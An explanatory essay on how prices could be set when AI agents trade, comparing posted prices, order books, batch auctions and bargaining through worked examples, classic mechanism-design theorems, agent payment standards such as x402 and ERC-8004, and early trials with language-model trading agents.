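# Setting prices when AI agents trade: central clearing, order books and combinations of the two

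## What AI agents trade and what an arbiter does

AI agents are software systems that turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out with little supervision. The plan may involve buying market data, renting computing time, booking a room or hiring another agent for part of the job. The seller may well be an agent too. The two can haggle, one can name a price that the other accepts or rejects, or both can send their offers to an automated operator that decides for them. Choosing among these methods is a question of market design, the part of economics that studies how a market's rules affect who trades and on what terms.

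An agent here is an AI system that makes offers and deals for a person or organisation, called its principal. Their goals can differ. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an agent's instructions to an incomplete contract, because no principal can spell out a preference for every case. The agent fills the gaps, sometimes wrongly. If each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, the mistakes barely move market prices. If many agents err in the same direction, for instance by favouring one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Many agents run on the same few models, so I would not assume their mistakes are independent.

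If a buyer values an hour of computing time at $10 and it costs the seller $3 to provide, the trade creates a surplus of $7 whatever price they agree on. The price determines how they split it, so at $9 the seller gets $6 and the buyer gets $1. A market's total surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over all trades, and its efficiency is that total as a share of the largest possible.

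Suppose three buyers value the hour at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers, each with one hour to sell, have costs of $3, $6 and $9. The largest possible surplus is $9, which comes from two trades between the $10 and $8 buyers and the $3 and $6 sellers. If agents instead meet at random and strike any deal that benefits both sides, the $10 buyer might meet the $9 seller, the $8 buyer the $6 seller and the $5 buyer the $3 seller. All three pairs would trade, for a surplus of 1 + 2 + 2 = $5, an efficiency of 56%.

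An arbiter is an automated operator that receives offers and decides who trades and at what price. If the offers are accurate, it can announce a price of $7, at which exactly two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, and achieve the full $9 surplus. But it has only the offers to work from. Suppose the third buyer's agent misreads its brief and bids $9 for an hour that its principal values at $5. The arbiter then serves the $10 and $9 bids at a price between $8 and $9. The surplus calculated from the offers is $10, but the principals actually gain $6.

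### Agent trade in late 2026

Most of what agents pay for is small and digital. OKX, a crypto exchange that has built payment tools for agents, gives examples in its developer documentation, such as a single answer from a language model, a generated image, or a report tracing funds on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). In a larger trade, one agent might commission marketing material from another.

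*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes three open standards that support this trade. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how an agent finds and calls outside tools and databases. The crypto company Coinbase launched x402, a payment standard, in May 2025. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, gives agents an identity and a track record on a blockchain.

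In an x402 purchase, an agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with its price and "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone unused for decades. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a token pegged to an ordinary currency, and repeats the request with the payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the server sends what the agent asked for. The buyer needs no account with the seller. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that Coinbase had given the protocol to a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

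ERC-8004 has three registries: one for identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. On those blockchains, only 3%, 4% and 15% of agents had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running, and the client feedback was nearly worthless because faking or wrecking a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

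At least two venues list agents' services for sale. One is OKX AI, a marketplace that OKX opened in beta on 30 June 2026. A company representative described it as "Upwork for Agents", after the freelancing site. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that builders list agents and set their prices in one half of the marketplace, while agents post work and pay on delivery in the other. Standardised services settle per call. For complex work, a contract holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. The other venue is the Bazaar, a catalogue of x402 services run by Coinbase.

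It is unclear how much AI agents trade. OKX's marketing chief thinks agent commerce could be a trillion-dollar market within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Measured amounts are far smaller. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents.

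They then traced the money and found that about 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the same wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% moved between linked wallets, which could be fake volume or a platform's internal bookkeeping. By value, trade between independent parties came to between $0.19 million and $20.3 million, a wide range because most of the remaining recipients are anonymous. The Bazaar's 25,163 listings on Base led to 811 distinct recipients, of whom only 249 had ever earned $10. Similarly, Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, concludes from a count across three blockchains that most x402 volume does not come from agents.

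Agents also trade in markets built for people. In August 2026 the exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade crypto from users' accounts. Agent OS has no built-in limit on losses, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026).

### Who gets a scarce resource

Aldridge calls the agent standards "connective" rather than "allocative". MCP lets an agent reach a resource, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 records who the agent is and how it has behaved. None of them determines who gets the resource when many agents want it.

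Aldridge works for a firm that is developing a trading venue and so has some interest in finding this gap, but the gap also appears in other work. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a review of twelve systems and standards for agent commerce, divides an agent's task into discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. Price and allocation are part of negotiation, while x402 operates at settlement, paying a price that the seller has already posted. The review adds that x402 and two rival payment standards do not establish that the seller did the work properly.

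The gap matters little for much of current trade. A seller of weather data, for example, can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so nobody has to go without and a posted price is enough. That may be why hardly anyone uses the x402 option that allows a variable charge. Ling and colleagues found it on 259 listings, 185 of which came from a single address that had never settled a payment.

When supply is limited, a posted price can give an item to a buyer who values it less than another buyer does, even if payment works correctly. Suppose one slot on a computing cluster costs the seller $2 to provide and has a posted price of $5. One agent's principal values the slot at $6 and another's at $20, and both agents request it in the same second. The first request wins. If it comes from the agent whose principal values the slot at $6, the surplus is $4 out of a possible $18, an efficiency of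 22%. The same problem can arise with hotel rooms on a given night and limited product releases.

### What "central" can mean

People who argue over whether agent markets need a central arbiter often mean different things by "central". The arbiter might set the price, match buyers with sellers, or settle trades by moving the money and the goods. A market can centralize some of these jobs and not others.

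Most ways of setting prices fit one of five designs. With a posted price, one party names a price and others accept or refuse it. An order book is a running list of buy and sell offers, which an exchange matches one by one as new offers arrive. A batch auction collects offers over an interval and clears them together at one price. In direct bargaining, two agents agree on a price between themselves. A blockchain exchange, in its most common form, is a pool of two tokens that anyone can trade against at a price set by a formula.

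| Design | Who names the price | Who matches | Who settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | One party, usually the seller | Nobody; the first taker gets the goods | A payment service, such as an x402 facilitator |
| Order book on an exchange | Each trader, in its own offers | The exchange's matching engine | The exchange or a clearing house |
| Batch auction | The arbiter, from the offers it has collected | The arbiter | The exchange or a clearing house |
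| Direct bargaining | The two agents | The agents, by finding each other | The agents, or an escrow contract |
| Blockchain exchange | A formula, from the tokens in the pool | The formula pairs each trader with the pool; a block builder orders the trades | The blockchain's network of computers |

An order book combines decentralised offers with centralised matching. Every price comes from a trader's own offer, but one engine collects all the offers and applies one rule to decide which of them are matched. Calling such a market "central" or "decentralised" is therefore unclear without specifying which part is meant.

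Even on blockchain exchanges, where no company owns the ledger, a single block builder chooses which trades go into each new block and in what order. Aldridge describes how a trader who controls the order can profit by buying just before a user's purchase, letting the user buy at a worse price, and selling immediately afterwards.

Direct bargaining can still include a central component. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for jobs between agents, the client and the provider can each propose the price. The money then sits in escrow, and one evaluator, named at the outset, decides whether the provider gets paid. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* describes a similar arrangement in which agents negotiate over messaging channels such as Telegram and settle on OKX's blockchain.

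### Cheaper deals and unplanned markets

There is a serious argument that AI agents lower the cost of bargaining enough for traders to do without an arbiter. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is named after Ronald Coase, the economist who explained the existence of firms by the cost of using markets. Agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts, so deals that were once not worth making become worthwhile.

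The same paper also lists two drawbacks, congestion and price obfuscation (making prices hard to compare). Congestion follows almost directly from the savings. Asking for a quote takes so little effort that a thousand buyers' agents might each ask fifty sellers, who would then have 50,000 requests to answer, most of which would not lead to a sale. If every buyer's agent and seller instead sent one offer to an arbiter, there would be 1,050 messages. An arbiter also needs offers in a standard form, which makes prices easier to compare but loses whatever the form leaves out. That loss is small for an hour of computing time but large for a piece of research.

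Shahidi and colleagues also argue that agents make more market designs workable, because they make it easier to find out what people want. Aldridge is more cautious, arguing that ranking hundreds of products for a user is a lot of work even for an agent, while reporting a few weights, such as how much price and battery life matter, is easy. An arbiter can therefore ask an agent for more information than it could ask a person, but not for a complete account of the user's preferences.

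*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts agent economies along two dimensions. The first is whether an economy is intentional, meaning somebody built it for a purpose, or emergent, meaning it grew up as agents spread. The second is how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. A sealed test market is intentional and impermeable. In an emergent and fully permeable economy, agents join the human economy as it stands.

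Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to that last case unless people change course. No single company can seal off the agent economy, so doing it would take coordination. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents, which would partly separate agents' rapid dealings from everyone else's money.

The "permeable" part of the forecast fits later developments well. Agents pay in stablecoins tied to the dollar, and on Binance they trade in the same markets as people. The "emergent" part fits less well, because companies deliberately designed the payment layer, with a foundation and a membership list. It does fit the allocation of scarce resources, which companies have not designed.

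### Four tests for a market design

Efficiency, as defined above, is the obvious test of a design. It measures the size of the surplus but not how the parties divide it, so a market could be 100% efficient while one side takes nearly all the surplus.

Stability means that prices and trading hold up under stress. A market that is efficient on an average day can still be very unstable. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading drove a sudden collapse in US share prices, as a warning of the kind of shock a permeable agent economy could pass on to everyone else.

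A design resists manipulation if nobody, including the arbiter, can profit by giving it false information or abusing a position within it. Early agent commerce resists manipulation poorly. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the count of 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in transaction fees, which the facilitators would pay.

The remaining test is fairness to slow participants, the people and agents whose orders take longer to reach the market. A design passes if equally good offers get equally good results regardless of the sender's speed. Selling the computing slot at a posted price of $5 fails this test, because the principal who valued the slot at $20 lost it to one who valued it at $6 when the other agent's request arrived a few milliseconds sooner. The design does keep the price stable, and buyers can't misstate a bid because they can only say yes or no.

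## Choosing how the price is found

The pricing rule affects both who trades and what they pay, and comparing several rules in one small market shows how much. Four agents each want to buy an hour of computing time, which their principals value at $10, $9, $7 and $5. Four sellers can each supply an hour, at costs of $2, $4, $6 and $8. Below, "the $7 buyer" means the agent whose principal values the hour at $7, and "the $6 seller" means the seller whose cost is $6.

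The largest possible surplus is $14, from three trades between the $10, $9 and $7 buyers and the $2, $4 and $6 sellers. The $5 buyer and the $8 seller should stay out, because spending $8 to supply an hour that someone values at $5 wastes $3.

### One market under different rules

At a posted price of $5, only the $2 and $4 sellers will supply, while all four buyers will accept (the $5 buyer neither gains nor loses). Two trades happen, and the buyers whose requests arrive first get the hours. The surplus is $13 if those are the $10 and $9 buyers, but $6 if they are the $7 and $5 buyers. The average over all possible pairs is $9.50, an efficiency of 68%.

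A posted price of $6.50 would have reached the full $14, since exactly three buyers and three sellers would accept it, but the platform would have to know that price in advance. If a price of $5 draws four acceptances for two hours of supply, the platform can tell that the price is too low, but not by how much.

In an order book, an offer that can't trade at once waits on the list. When a new offer meets a waiting one, the two trade at the waiting offer's price. Suppose everyone offers their true value or cost and the order of arrival is unlucky. The $8 seller comes first and asks $8, which the $10 buyer accepts. The $6 seller then asks $6, and the $9 buyer accepts. The $7 buyer takes the $4 seller's offer, and the $5 buyer takes the $2 seller's. Everybody trades, the price falls from $8 to $2, and the surplus is 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $11, or 79% of the maximum.

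Each of those deals benefited both sides, but together they leave the $8 seller supplying an hour and the $5 buyer using one. Resale could fix this if the $8 seller paid the $5 buyer $6.50 for its hour and passed that hour on to the $10 buyer, which would leave both the $8 seller and the $5 buyer $1.50 better off. Resale works for interchangeable hours on a cluster, but not for a report that one client commissioned.

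In a batch auction, the arbiter collects all eight offers before matching any. It ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then pairs them in order as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. This matches $10 with $2, $9 with $4 and $7 with $6, and stops at $5 and $8. Any price between $6 and $7 is a clearing price, meaning that the number of hours wanted equals the number offered. If the arbiter picks the midpoint, $6.50, the buyers gain $6.50 in total and the sellers $7.50. The order in which offers arrive makes no difference, but waiting for them has a drawback that depends on the timing of the batches.

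### The gain from a false bid

The batch auction reaches $14 only if the offers are honest, and the midpoint rule gives traders a reason to lie. If the $7 buyer bids $7, it pays $6.50 and gains $0.50. If it bids $6.20, it is still the third-highest bidder and still covers the $6 ask. The clearing price must then fall between $6 and $6.20, so the midpoint drops to $6.10 and the buyer gains $0.90. The other two buyers also pay 40 cents less, and the sellers receive 40 cents less per trade.

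So far the lie has only moved money between agents. But the $6 seller has the same incentive to lie, and might ask $6.80. That is more than the $6.20 bid, so the arbiter matches only two pairs and the surplus falls to $13. Both agents miss a trade that would have helped them.

A buyer who shades a bid risks losing the trade, and a buyer with a higher value has more to lose. The $10 buyer could also bid $6.20 and push the price down, but it would risk a gain of $3.50 to save 40 cents.

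A pricing rule is truthful if no trader can gain by misreporting. A posted price is truthful because a buyer can only accept or refuse, and should accept whenever it values the item above the price. Ideally, a rule would be truthful and also always find the best set of trades.

### What no pricing rule can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in the simplest market, with one buyer, one seller and one item that they cannot split. Each trader knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a range. The two draws are independent, every value in each range has some chance of occurring, and the ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain. No rule can then meet all four of these conditions:

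- It is truthful, in the sense that each trader does best on average by reporting its real value if the other does the same.
- Participation is voluntary, so a trader who knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.

Traders can profit from private information about what a good is worth to them. A buyer who values a good at $9 can bid as if it were worth $6, so a rule that keeps the buyer honest has to leave it at least as well off as the lower bid would. The same goes for the seller. If the buyer values the good at $9 and the seller values it at $2, an arbiter could make lying pointless by charging the buyer the lowest bid that would still have won, $2, and paying the seller the highest ask that would still have sold, $9. Each trader then gains $7, but the trade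 creates only $7 in total, so somebody has to put in the other $7.

Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the subsidy needed for every worthwhile trade to happen when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If that range is $0 to $10, an outsider would have to contribute about $1.67 per pair of traders on average, which is as much as the entire expected surplus. Without the subsidy, the best possible rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $2.50, and it captures about 84% of that surplus.

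One simple way of haggling reaches this limit. Both traders name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, a buyer names two-thirds of its value plus $0.83, and a seller names two-thirds of its cost plus $2.50. The $7 buyer offers $5.50 and the $6 seller asks $6.50, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created $1 of surplus. The $7 buyer would trade with the $4 seller, which asks about $5.17.

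If the eight agents are paired as in the unlucky order book example and bargain this way, the $10 buyer and the $8 seller also fail to agree. The other three pairs trade, for a surplus of $9. With luckier pairings, the agents can reach the full $14. Direct bargaining can therefore lose surplus through unlucky pairings, as an order book can, and also through bluffing.

Agents can't escape the theorem by giving up on honesty and bargaining well, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, an intermediary could ask both traders for their real values in confidence, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the intermediary would also have gained by playing the original game differently, which contradicts the equilibrium. So a truthful rule can achieve whatever a bargaining game achieves,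 and the theorem's limit applies to both.

This limits the argument that easier bargaining makes arbiters unnecessary. Shahidi and colleagues are right that agents make it easier to find partners and exchange messages. But the loss here comes from what each side keeps secret, and more messages don't remove the reason for keeping it secret. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, notes that bargaining over time can eventually reach the efficient trade, but the delay loses value and there is no overall gain.

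### What each way out costs

A market design has to give up at least one of the four conditions. Aldridge lists honesty as one that can be given up, with posted-price bargaining as the example. That looks mistaken, because traders have no reason to lie when prices are posted, and because the revelation principle shows that any outcome reached through dishonest reports can also be reached through honest ones. The remaining options are to subsidize the market, make participation compulsory or accept some lost trades.

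With a subsidy, the arbiter in the eight-trader market would charge each buyer $6, the lowest clearing price, and pay each seller $7, the highest. All three good trades happen, nobody gains by misreporting, and the arbiter loses $3 in total. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. A platform might accept this loss to attract agents. However, a principal who controls both a buyer and a seller could collect the subsidy by trading with itself, and self-payments are already common on x402.

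Dropping voluntary participation also works. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found rules that are efficient, truthful on average and need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose under them once they know their own value. Two departments of one company could agree to such a rule for a shared cluster before either knows what its agents will need next month, but a public marketplace has no comparable way to hold its members to the rule.

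The remaining option is to accept some lost trades, most simply by posting a fixed price. McAfee showed that with one buyer and one seller, a fixed price captures a share of the surplus at least as large as the seller's or the buyer's probability of accepting it, whichever is smaller. If 60% of possible sellers and 70% of possible buyers would accept, the price captures at least 60% of the surplus. When the median buyer's value is higher than the median seller's cost, any price between the two therefore captures at least half.

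This is only a minimum. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, a posted price of $5 captures 75%, against 84% for the best possible rule. Posted prices also tend to lose the largest share where there was little to gain anyway. The best case for posted prices is that they need only a rough idea of the market and leave traders little to decide, so there is not much room for mistakes. An agent that misreads its brief can wrongly accept or refuse, but it can't distort the price for others.

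Some ways around the theorem change its assumptions. If the seller's cost can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's value only $0 or $3, a price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. McAfee lists other exceptions, such as divisible goods and correlated values, where one side's report helps to check the other's. Garratt and Pycia found in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse. A household buying a car may well be that risk-averse, but a company whose agents make thousands of 32-cent purchases is less likely to be.

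An arbiter that owns the only route to market can make matters worse for traders, even if its rules are truthful. In the $0 to $10 case, the rule that maximises its profit allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by $5 or more. A $9 buyer would pay $7, a $2 seller would receive $4, and the arbiter would keep $3. The $7 buyer and the $4 seller would not trade. Total surplus falls to half of what is possible, and the arbiter takes half of that.

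### McAfee's rule

The loss can be much smaller in a market with several traders on each side. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents a rule under which every buyer and seller does best by reporting their true value, whatever the others do. At most, the rule prevents one mutually beneficial trade, the least valuable one.

The arbiter ranks the offers as in a batch auction and finds the last pair that should trade, here the $7 buyer and the $6 seller. It then averages the offers of the first pair that should not trade, the $5 buyer and the $8 seller, to get $6.50. If the last pair that should trade would both accept that price, as they would here, all three pairs that should trade do so at $6.50, and the surplus is the full $14.

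The $7 buyer can no longer gain by bidding $6.20. The price comes from two participants who do not trade, so it would stay at $6.50, and the buyer would lose its hour because its bid was below the price.

If the $8 seller is replaced by one whose cost is $12, the average of the excluded offers rises to $8.50, which is more than the $7 buyer will pay. The arbiter then uses a second procedure, which drops the last good pair and sets prices equal to their offers. The $10 and $9 buyers each pay $7, and the $2 and $4 sellers each receive $6. One worthwhile trade is lost, the surplus falls from $14 to $13, and the arbiter keeps $2. Bidding honestly is still the best strategy. The $7 buyer could get an hour only by bidding at least $8.50. All three good pairs would then trade at $8.50, and the buyer would pay $1.50 more than the hour is worth to its principal.

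The arbiter can keep much more than $2. If three buyers valued the hour at $10, three sellers had costs of $2, and the excluded offers were far enough apart to trigger the fallback, two pairs would trade. The buyers would each pay $10, the sellers would each receive $2, and the arbiter would keep the entire $16 difference. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) points out this weakness and proposes a truthful version in which everything the buyers pay goes to the sellers, though it can still lose one trade.

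The money also gives the arbiter a reason to cheat. In the original market it earns nothing, but if it secretly deleted the $8 seller's offer, it would have no excluded pair to average, so it would use the second procedure and earn $2. McAfee's rule stops traders from gaining by lying, but it doesn't prevent this kind of cheating by the arbiter.

### Why size helps

A larger market weakens the incentive to lie even without a truthful rule. In the example, there was a dollar between the $7 buyer's value and the nearest ask. With 400 buyers and 400 sellers spread over the same range of values, the nearest offer would typically be a cent or two away, and a buyer that bid 80 cents below its value would probably lose its trade. Its bid would also be very unlikely to set the price.

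*The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a batch auction that uses the highest clearing price. Sellers have no reason to misreport under that rule, so only buyers bid below their true values. When all values are equally likely and there are *m* traders on each side, a buyer bids *m*/(*m* + 1) of its value. A buyer who values the hour at $7 would bid $5.60 in a market with four traders on each side, and $6.93 with a hundred.

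The result was compared with a fixed price, set at the level that would balance supply and demand in an infinitely large market. If more traders accept the price on one side than on the other, a lottery decides who trades.

| Traders on each side | Surplus lost in the batch auction | Surplus lost with the fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 14.6% |
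| 12 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The fixed price loses more because who gets to trade does not depend on how much each trader would gain. A buyer who would gain $5 is as likely to lose the lottery as one who would gain 5 cents. The batch auction ranks traders by their bids, and it loses far less even though some of those bids are false.

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) extends the result to rules such as the midpoint, where both sides misreport. In any equilibrium, each trader's misreport shrinks at least in proportion to 1/*m*, and the share of surplus lost shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*². The lost share shrinks faster because misreporting only prevents trades between buyers and sellers whose values are close together. As the market grows, those trades become less valuable while the total surplus grows.

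The working paper, Rustichini (1992), also gave rates for two truthful alternatives. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* under a rule that, like McAfee's, can charge buyers one price and pay sellers another, and only in proportion to 1/√*m* under a fixed price. So in a large market the ordinary batch auction does better than either, even though its bids are slightly dishonest. The truthful rules have the advantage that an agent needs no strategy, so it can't choose a bad one.

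Satterthwaite and Williams report that when the numbers of buyers and sellers differ, the limit on misreporting depends on the smaller number. A market with a thousand agents bidding to one provider of a specialised model is therefore still thin. So is one where an agent wants a report on a particular company and finds three others able to write it. The theory also assumes that each trader wants one unit and bids independently, whereas a firm that bids on behalf of a thousand principals with a common strategy behaves more like one very large buyer.

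### Hayek, Lange and the knowledge problem

Central clearing puts the calculation in one place, and economists have argued about that since long before AI. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not use resources sensibly without real market prices. Friedrich Hayek gave the objection its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). His argument goes roughly like this:

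1. If a single mind knew every value, cost and production method, finding the best allocation would be a matter of calculation.
2. No single mind does. Each person knows a small part, and much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words.
3. A planner therefore can't collect the facts in time, and some of them it can't collect at all.
4. Prices make collection unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people who use tin economise without having to know why.
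5. Prices can do this only if they come from the decisions of the people who hold the knowledge. A planner who sets them by decree cuts off the information it needs.

The main reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). He was answering Mises, since Hayek's essay had not yet appeared, but his reply also bears on Hayek's argument. Lange thought planners could set prices without the facts. They could announce a price, see how much people wanted to buy and sell at it, then raise it if there was a shortage or lower it if there was a surplus.

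In the computing example, the planner might start at $5 and find four buyers but only two sellers. It would raise the price until the numbers matched, with three of each at, say, $6.50, and so reach the best outcome without learning anyone's value. In a late essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange went further and suggested that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

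Hayek thought trial and error would be too slow and could work only for standard goods. An arbiter that can query every agent many times a second largely solves the speed problem, but the limit to standard goods remains. A single price can cover every hour on a given type of chip, but research jobs differ too much for that. Lange's procedure also relies on honest answers, and the $7 buyer could claim it would refuse $6.50, hoping the arbiter would then try $6.10.

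Hayek's objection applies less to a batch auction, because the arbiter computes the price from the traders' offers and doesn't estimate what an hour is worth. The knowledge stays with the traders, even though the arbiter does the arithmetic. Satterthwaite and Williams presented their work as a response to Hayek's call to explain how people with "only partial knowledge" reach a solution together. The objection would apply in full to an arbiter that set prices from its own model of the market, without taking offers.

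A newer version of the argument applies to the agents themselves. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an April 2026 essay, claims that agent markets are closer to planning than to markets. It argues that principals give their agents goals in advance, much as planners set production targets, and that negotiation only reveals a price those goals already implied. Human Progress, a pro-market website, argues similarly about AI planners that prices don't exist for a computer to collect until people have bid for things.

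The Mises Wire essay confuses what the goals jointly imply with what anyone knows. In the eight-trader market, the eight briefs together imply a clearing price of $6 to $7, but no agent, principal or arbiter holds all eight, so nobody knows the price until the offers meet. Hayek described this situation. As evidence, the essay cites digital advertising, where it puts fraud at 20% to 30% of spending. Fraud on that scale mostly shows that buyers can't tell what they are buying, which would be a problem under any pricing rule.

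The essay is more convincing about knowledge that people acquire only by choosing. Someone may not know that a shorter walk is worth $2 to them until they are standing in the more expensive shop. An agent with fixed instructions will miss this unless it asks. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog in the Hayekian tradition, argues that the difficult part of delegation is now stating and learning about preferences, rather than carrying out trades. This problem affects order books and direct bargaining as much as central clearing, because in all of them the agent can act only on the preferences it knows.

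Hayek's argument also has supporters among people who build AI systems. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, cite him in objecting to a central orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to other agents, because they worry that it becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In their system, agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task, and each winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The highest bid wins, so the design still has a central rule for matching, but no orchestrator decides which agent is suited to which step.

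### How much the rules do by themselves

Experiments suggest that a good set of rules can work with traders who calculate much less well than the theory so far assumes. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published a study of classroom markets in which each student had a private value or cost and called out bids and offers. According to Aldridge, these markets became nearly fully efficient almost immediately, even when there were few traders and they did not know each other's values.

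Gode and Sunder (1993) then replaced the human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers, with no memory and no attempt to make a profit. A budget constraint stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from selling below their cost. That constraint alone brought efficiency close to 100%. Random traders without it did noticeably worse.

The eight-trader market shows why the constraint against trading at a loss is so powerful. If traders obey it and keep trading until no profitable deal is left, the surplus can only be $11, $12 or $14, so the worst case is 79% of the maximum, however badly they bid. The constraint helps more when one of the traders should stay out. If a $12 seller replaces the $8 one, unconstrained traders might all trade, for a surplus of $7. Under the constraint, the $12 seller never finds a buyer and the surplus is at least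 $9. Random bidding usually does better than the worst case because buyers with high values bid more on average and so tend to trade first.

This is encouraging for markets with imperfect agents, but it depends on a constraint that agent markets don't automatically have. Gode and Sunder's experiment capped each bid at the trader's true value, which a spending limit on an agent's wallet doesn't do. An agent with $50 in its wallet can pay $9 for an hour that its principal values at $5. To get the benefit, the principal has to set a correct ceiling for each purchase. The result also concerns only efficiency. A random bidder with a $10 value may well pay $9.90, which is bad for its principal but doesn't change the total gains from trade.

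The other condition is that traders' mistakes are independent, as the random bids in the experiment were. Hadfield and Koh need the same assumption for prices to keep reflecting what people want. Suppose the four buyers' agents each misjudge their principal's value by $1, two too high and two too low, and bid $11, $8, $8 and $4. The same three buyers win, the surplus is still $14, and the midpoint price rises only from $6.50 to $7.

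If all four agents run on the same model and all overestimate by $4, the bids are $14, $13, $11 and $9. Four trades now clear at $8.50. The surplus falls only modestly, to $11, but the sellers together gain $14 while the buyers together lose $3. An arbiter that saw only the offers would calculate a surplus of $27 and conclude that the market was doing very well.

Adding traders doesn't fix this kind of error. Satterthwaite and Williams suggested that limits on traders' reasoning are unimportant in large markets, because honest bidding is nearly optimal there and takes little thought. That holds for agents that know their principals' values and only have to decide how much to shade their bids. When thousands of agents share the same mistake about those values, the market price is off by the full mistake, so agents that check their bids against the price will find no discrepancy.

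## What trials with language-model agents show

Language-model agents differ from the traders in the classic experiments. They can read a market's rules and argue over a price, which Gode and Sunder's random bidders could not do. They may also have only a rough idea of what something is worth to their principals, whereas Vernon Smith's students knew their private values exactly. Since 2025, several teams have tested such agents in small markets, but few have directly compared free dealing with a central rule.

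### What a trial can measure

Efficiency alone can miss large differences between principals. Suppose the agents in the eight-trader market, where the clearing price is between $6 and $7, haggle in pairs. The $10 buyer pays the $2 seller $9, the $9 buyer pays the $4 seller $4.50, and the $7 buyer pays the $6 seller $6.50. These are the right three trades, so the surplus is the full $14, yet one principal paid twice as much as another for an identical hour. Measuring how far each price is from the clearing price shows this difference. The three prices differ from $6.50, the middle of the clearing range, by $2.50, $2 and $0, an average of $1.50.

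Both measures require the experimenter to know what the goods are worth to each principal, which is easy if the experimenter assigned the values. When people trade their own belongings, the experimenter has to compare the prices that different principals got instead, or ask people whether they are happy with their trades.

A fair comparison of two sets of rules also has to hold everything else equal, including the models the agents run on, the goods they trade and how much they know about their principals. If the agents in the central market receive an exact list of preferences and the haggling agents have only a five-minute interview to go on, the trial mostly measures the effect of that difference in information.

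### The stronger model gets the better price

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then traded for each person on Slack and couldn't check back with them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

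Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The same people offered the same belongings in every run, so differences between the models' results are unlikely to come from the people or their goods.

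A person's agent closed about two more deals when it ran on Opus than when it ran on Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and the Opus agents got $3.64 more per item on average. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

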